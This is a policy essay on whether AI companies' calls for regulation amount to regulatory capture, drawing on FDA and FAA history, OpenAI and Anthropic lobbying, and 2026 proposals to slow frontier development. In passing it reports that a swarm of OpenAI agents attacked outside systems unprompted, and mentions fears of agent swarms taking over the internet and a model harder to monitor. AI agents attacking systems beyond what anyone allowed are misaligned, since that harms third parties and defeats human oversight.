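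Access to the models would reduce the companies' advantage in information, but an agency also needs people who know what to look for, and AI companies can pay them more. The outside scientists Marcus proposes would help supply that expertise, but they might not be fully independent. Many of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry influence over academic research, so the agency would have to check who funded its reviewers.

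Marcus's one suggestion about funding, in a passage about copyright in the written replies, was that AI companies should pay for inspections of their systems. The FDA has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and the fees now cover more than half of its spending on human drugs. They paid for more reviewers, and drugs reached patients sooner. But every five years the agency negotiates the terms with industry, including its deadlines for decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the strict definition of capture, and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, it suggests that an AI agency should take the companies' money without letting them negotiate how fast it works.

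Outside experts don't help much if officials can ignore them. In November 2020, an FDA advisory panel considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. None of its 11 voting members accepted the company's favorable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three members of the panel resigned. Marcus wanted outside experts to have the power to demand data, but he didn't say whether their verdict would bind the agency.

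The FDA has also resisted pressure. In 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept asking for better evidence despite the company's complaints. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Kelsey could hold out because the law let her demand evidence before the drug went on sale. Marcus's safety case would give AI reviewers a similar power.

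Aviation is a less reassuring model than Marcus suggests. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, partly because the agency doesn't have enough specialists. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, even though aviation had everything on Kornbluh's list. A House committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient."

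Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers rather than companies or models, so that engineers have professional standards to help them resist an employer's demands. The 737 MAX shows how hard resisting can be, since the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still depended on the company for their pay. Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would also police themselves. Stigler used occupational licensing as one of his examples of how a group keeps out competitors.

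Other institutions limited the damage from the FAA's failure. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, accident investigators traced the cause, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. If an AI agency, outside scientists, courts and foreign regulators can each act without the others' permission, a company has to win over all of them. Marcus's plan includes most of these parts, and their independence is a better argument for it than the ones he gave the senators, which were mainly about speed, expertise and gaps in the law. He did not explain who would choose the reviewers or how to stop officials from leaving for jobs at the companies. But he repeatedly told the senators that he was not an expert on designing agencies, and he urged them to consult people who were.

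Much of the protection could be lost if a federal AI license blocked lawsuits against the company that held it. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of a medical device before sale blocks many state-law suits over the device's safety. A year later it declined to give drug companies similar protection over their warning labels. An AI license could have either effect, depending on how Congress wrote it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If the final wording made federal approval a defense in court, a captured agency could protect a company from the lawsuits that Hawley wanted as an alternative to an agency.

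## Whether a company's call for regulation is a sign of capture

Marcus at first believed that Sam Altman wanted regulation for good reasons. Before the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman told Marcus that he supported an international agency for AI, which Marcus had been promoting. Marcus said Altman should tell the Senate, but didn't expect him to. During the hearing, Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically." Three weeks later, Marcus still thought Altman's request for regulation was more than a ploy to keep small competitors out, but by then he argued that sincerity made little difference.

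By August 2024 Marcus had changed his mind about Altman, writing in the Guardian that he, the Senate and the American people had probably been "played." Altman had told Senator Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, but he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, a startup investor. In May 2025 Marcus wrote that he probably shouldn't have believed Altman, and that Altman had also failed to mention owning the OpenAI Startup Fund.

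The omissions are a good reason to doubt what Altman says about his own finances. They are weaker evidence about whether he wanted regulation, and OpenAI's lobbying is a better guide to that.

### Accusations of self-interest

Other critics distrusted the companies' motives from the start. In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture. He argued on X that fear of catastrophe would lead governments to restrict open-source AI, which would leave a few companies in control. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving its models away and such restrictions would have hurt it.

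Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking capture. Altman had responded to the same suspicion that May, writing that capture was bad and that rules should leave small startups and less capable models alone. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic had always argued for well-considered regulation, even when critics accused it of hype or capture.

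The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) made the most forceful defense in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb," and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei's history supports this last point, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

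I'd be hard to believe, after this, that executives simply invented the danger.

A sincere executive can still want a rule that mainly helps his own company. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how bans on Sunday liquor sales suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold liquor while the shops were shut. An AI executive can both believe in a rule and profit from it, so Marcus was right in 2023 to put little weight on sincerity.

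### What the companies did about actual bills

Marcus accuses OpenAI of lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation. TIME published the main evidence in June 2023. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, one of its earlier models, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have brought much stricter legal duties. The European Parliament's later draft did not apply that label to all general-purpose models, but this doesn't prove that the paper was the reason. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request.

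The paper predates the hearing by eight months, so Marcus's "even as" is slightly inaccurate, but the two positions are still hard to reconcile. In Brussels OpenAI argued that risk depends on how people use a model, whereas in Washington Altman wanted to license models by what they can do. He could reply that GPT-3 fell well below the level he had in mind. Marcus also says that Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU. In May 2023 Altman said that the company would try to comply and would stop operating there if it couldn't, and within days he said it had no plans to leave.

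A clearer test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Altman had told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on the few leading companies, which is where the bill would have put it. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California.

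Anthropic first asked California to weaken the bill by dropping a planned new regulator and limiting the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. After the bill's sponsor made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, which Marcus had urged him to sign despite thinking it wouldn't be nearly enough.

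OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if Altman had gone on to support strict ones. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation should not slow American AI down. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would be, and Altman, who had proposed licensing two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous." Cruz's question invited that answer, but Altman did not take the opportunity to defend a lighter form of approval.

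This record fits Marcus's worry about weak rules better than LeCun's worry about strict ones. OpenAI called for strict regulation in general but resisted specific rules. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It weakened SB 1047, then cautiously supported it while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

### The call to slow down

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), the essay behind that call, Amodei admitted that the measures Anthropic had backed until then, such as transparency laws, were "not enough," and said they had felt like all that was possible.

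He went further on September 12, when he wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all backed him within nine hours.

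David Sacks responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." This is a poor test because a company could sincerely want limits on everyone and still not slow down alone, since it may lose customers to a rival that builds the same systems anyway.

Anthropic, acting alone, committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and it later delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, was not satisfied. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026),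 added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

The companies also wanted help with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to build AI more slowly might make customers wait longer and pay more, much as a cartel would. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Anthropic had earlier asked only for guidance on what safety cooperation current law allows, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

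*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." A broad exemption would be dangerous, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to build could also end up discussing prices. An exemption only for safety talks with government officials present would carry less risk. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would mostly avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

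### The draft bill and the November plan

Since motives are hard to establish, it is more useful to look at what a company proposes. Anthropic provided two examples that autumn. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress. On November 30 Amodei (2026) outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

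| Question | October draft bill | November plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote it? | Anthropic, which circulated it privately | Amodei, who published it |
| Who bears the cost? | The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model | Frontier developers would pay for assessments and audits, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next |
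| Who checks compliance? | Evaluators, who would need no license | Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies, with a government able to block training or release |
| Which stricter rules would it displace? | Some state laws | Few, because states could go further in most areas |

Authorship matters least of the four, because companies often draft bills and they know the technology. The secrecy is more troubling, because it let Anthropic propose a starting text before its critics could read it. After they did, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Marcus has long asked for independent scientists to be present when companies meet lawmakers, and this episode suggests that outside scrutiny can improve a bill.

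Sacks objected mainly to the cost of the November plan, which he called obvious "regulatory capture." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family." He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an assessment cost $1 million and each version of a model needed its own, a lab with one model would pay $1 million, while a firm that adapts models for 100 clients would pay $100 million.

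The objection is strong if the law covers every custom model. Amodei presents his plan as legislation for frontier AI, and Congress could exempt adapted versions of a model that has already passed. The difficulty with a wide exemption, as VandeHei and Allen note, is that people can strip the safeguards from a small model they have downloaded.

The waiting period is less useful to an incumbent than a fixed cost, because it slows the incumbent's own research and doesn't protect it from startups. But it doesn't help rivals catch up either. If one lab finishes a model 60 days before its rival and both must wait 90 days before using their models to build the next, the leader is still 60 days ahead.

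The two proposals differ most on enforcement. Under the draft bill, a government with doubts about a model would have to allow its release unless it could persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent. Marcus's safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei's September plan relied on embedded evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block training and releases. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who selects and pays them.

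On state laws, the November plan is a clear improvement on the draft. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), and he says that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate," strongly agrees on both points. Anthropic can also point out that Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal law. But Amodei's phrase "in most areas" leaves room for exceptions, and the October draft is a reason to read the eventual bill closely.

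The draft bill has more of the features that worry Marcus than the November plan has. Neither meets Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, which requires regulation that actually serves the industry. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### The same charge from opposite sides

Opponents of new rules often present Amodei's proposals as a route to capture. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. It lists restrictions on open-source AI as the first pillar of Amodei's program. Anthropic would benefit if free rivals disappeared, but open models are hard to recall, which is a separate reason to test them before release.

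In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups spread such accusations because they want AI left unregulated. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

People who want stronger rules also make the charge. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both sides can use the word "capture" because it covers both failures Marcus described in 2023. Sacks warns of rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, while Noah warns against letting those companies choose their own rules.

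It therefore helps to ask anyone who alleges capture which rule they would accept. In September Sacks wanted the companies to slow down voluntarily, and on September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Marcus criticized self-regulation on PBS News that evening. On October 5 he told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's self-policing approach left infrastructure vulnerable, as Moriarty reported. A company can expect to be accused of capture by Sacks if it asks for a law and by Marcus if it promises to police itself.

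Marcus has used both versions himself. The Fortune essay he co-wrote earlier in 2026 made much the same argument against mandatory approval as Sacks made in November. By September he was more worried about having no binding rules at all. Four days after Amodei's essay, Marcus (2026) responded in *Sam Altman says trust me* to Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but not to Amodei. He wrote that he had "zero confidence" that Altman would choose to do the right thing, and that this was precisely why the country needed federal regulation. He complained that OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

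Altman was moving back toward regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. On November 30 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, which is much closer to his 2023 position than to his 2025 one. The timing fits Marcus's earlier explanation, that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room," but it also fits the possibility that the attacks by OpenAI's own agents changed his mind.

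Marcus and Amodei now want many of the same things, including outside checks, binding federal rules and liability alongside regulation, but they disagree about the danger. Amodei fears that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, while Marcus doubts that AI will ever attack people on its own and worries more about criminals and careless companies.

The proposal Marcus praised that September was the framework Hawley and Blumenthal had published in 2023. It would create an independent body to license developers of the most sophisticated models, which is in tension with his criticism of mandatory approval a few months earlier. But two senators wrote it rather than a company, and it calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, specifically to prevent capture and limit the revolving door.
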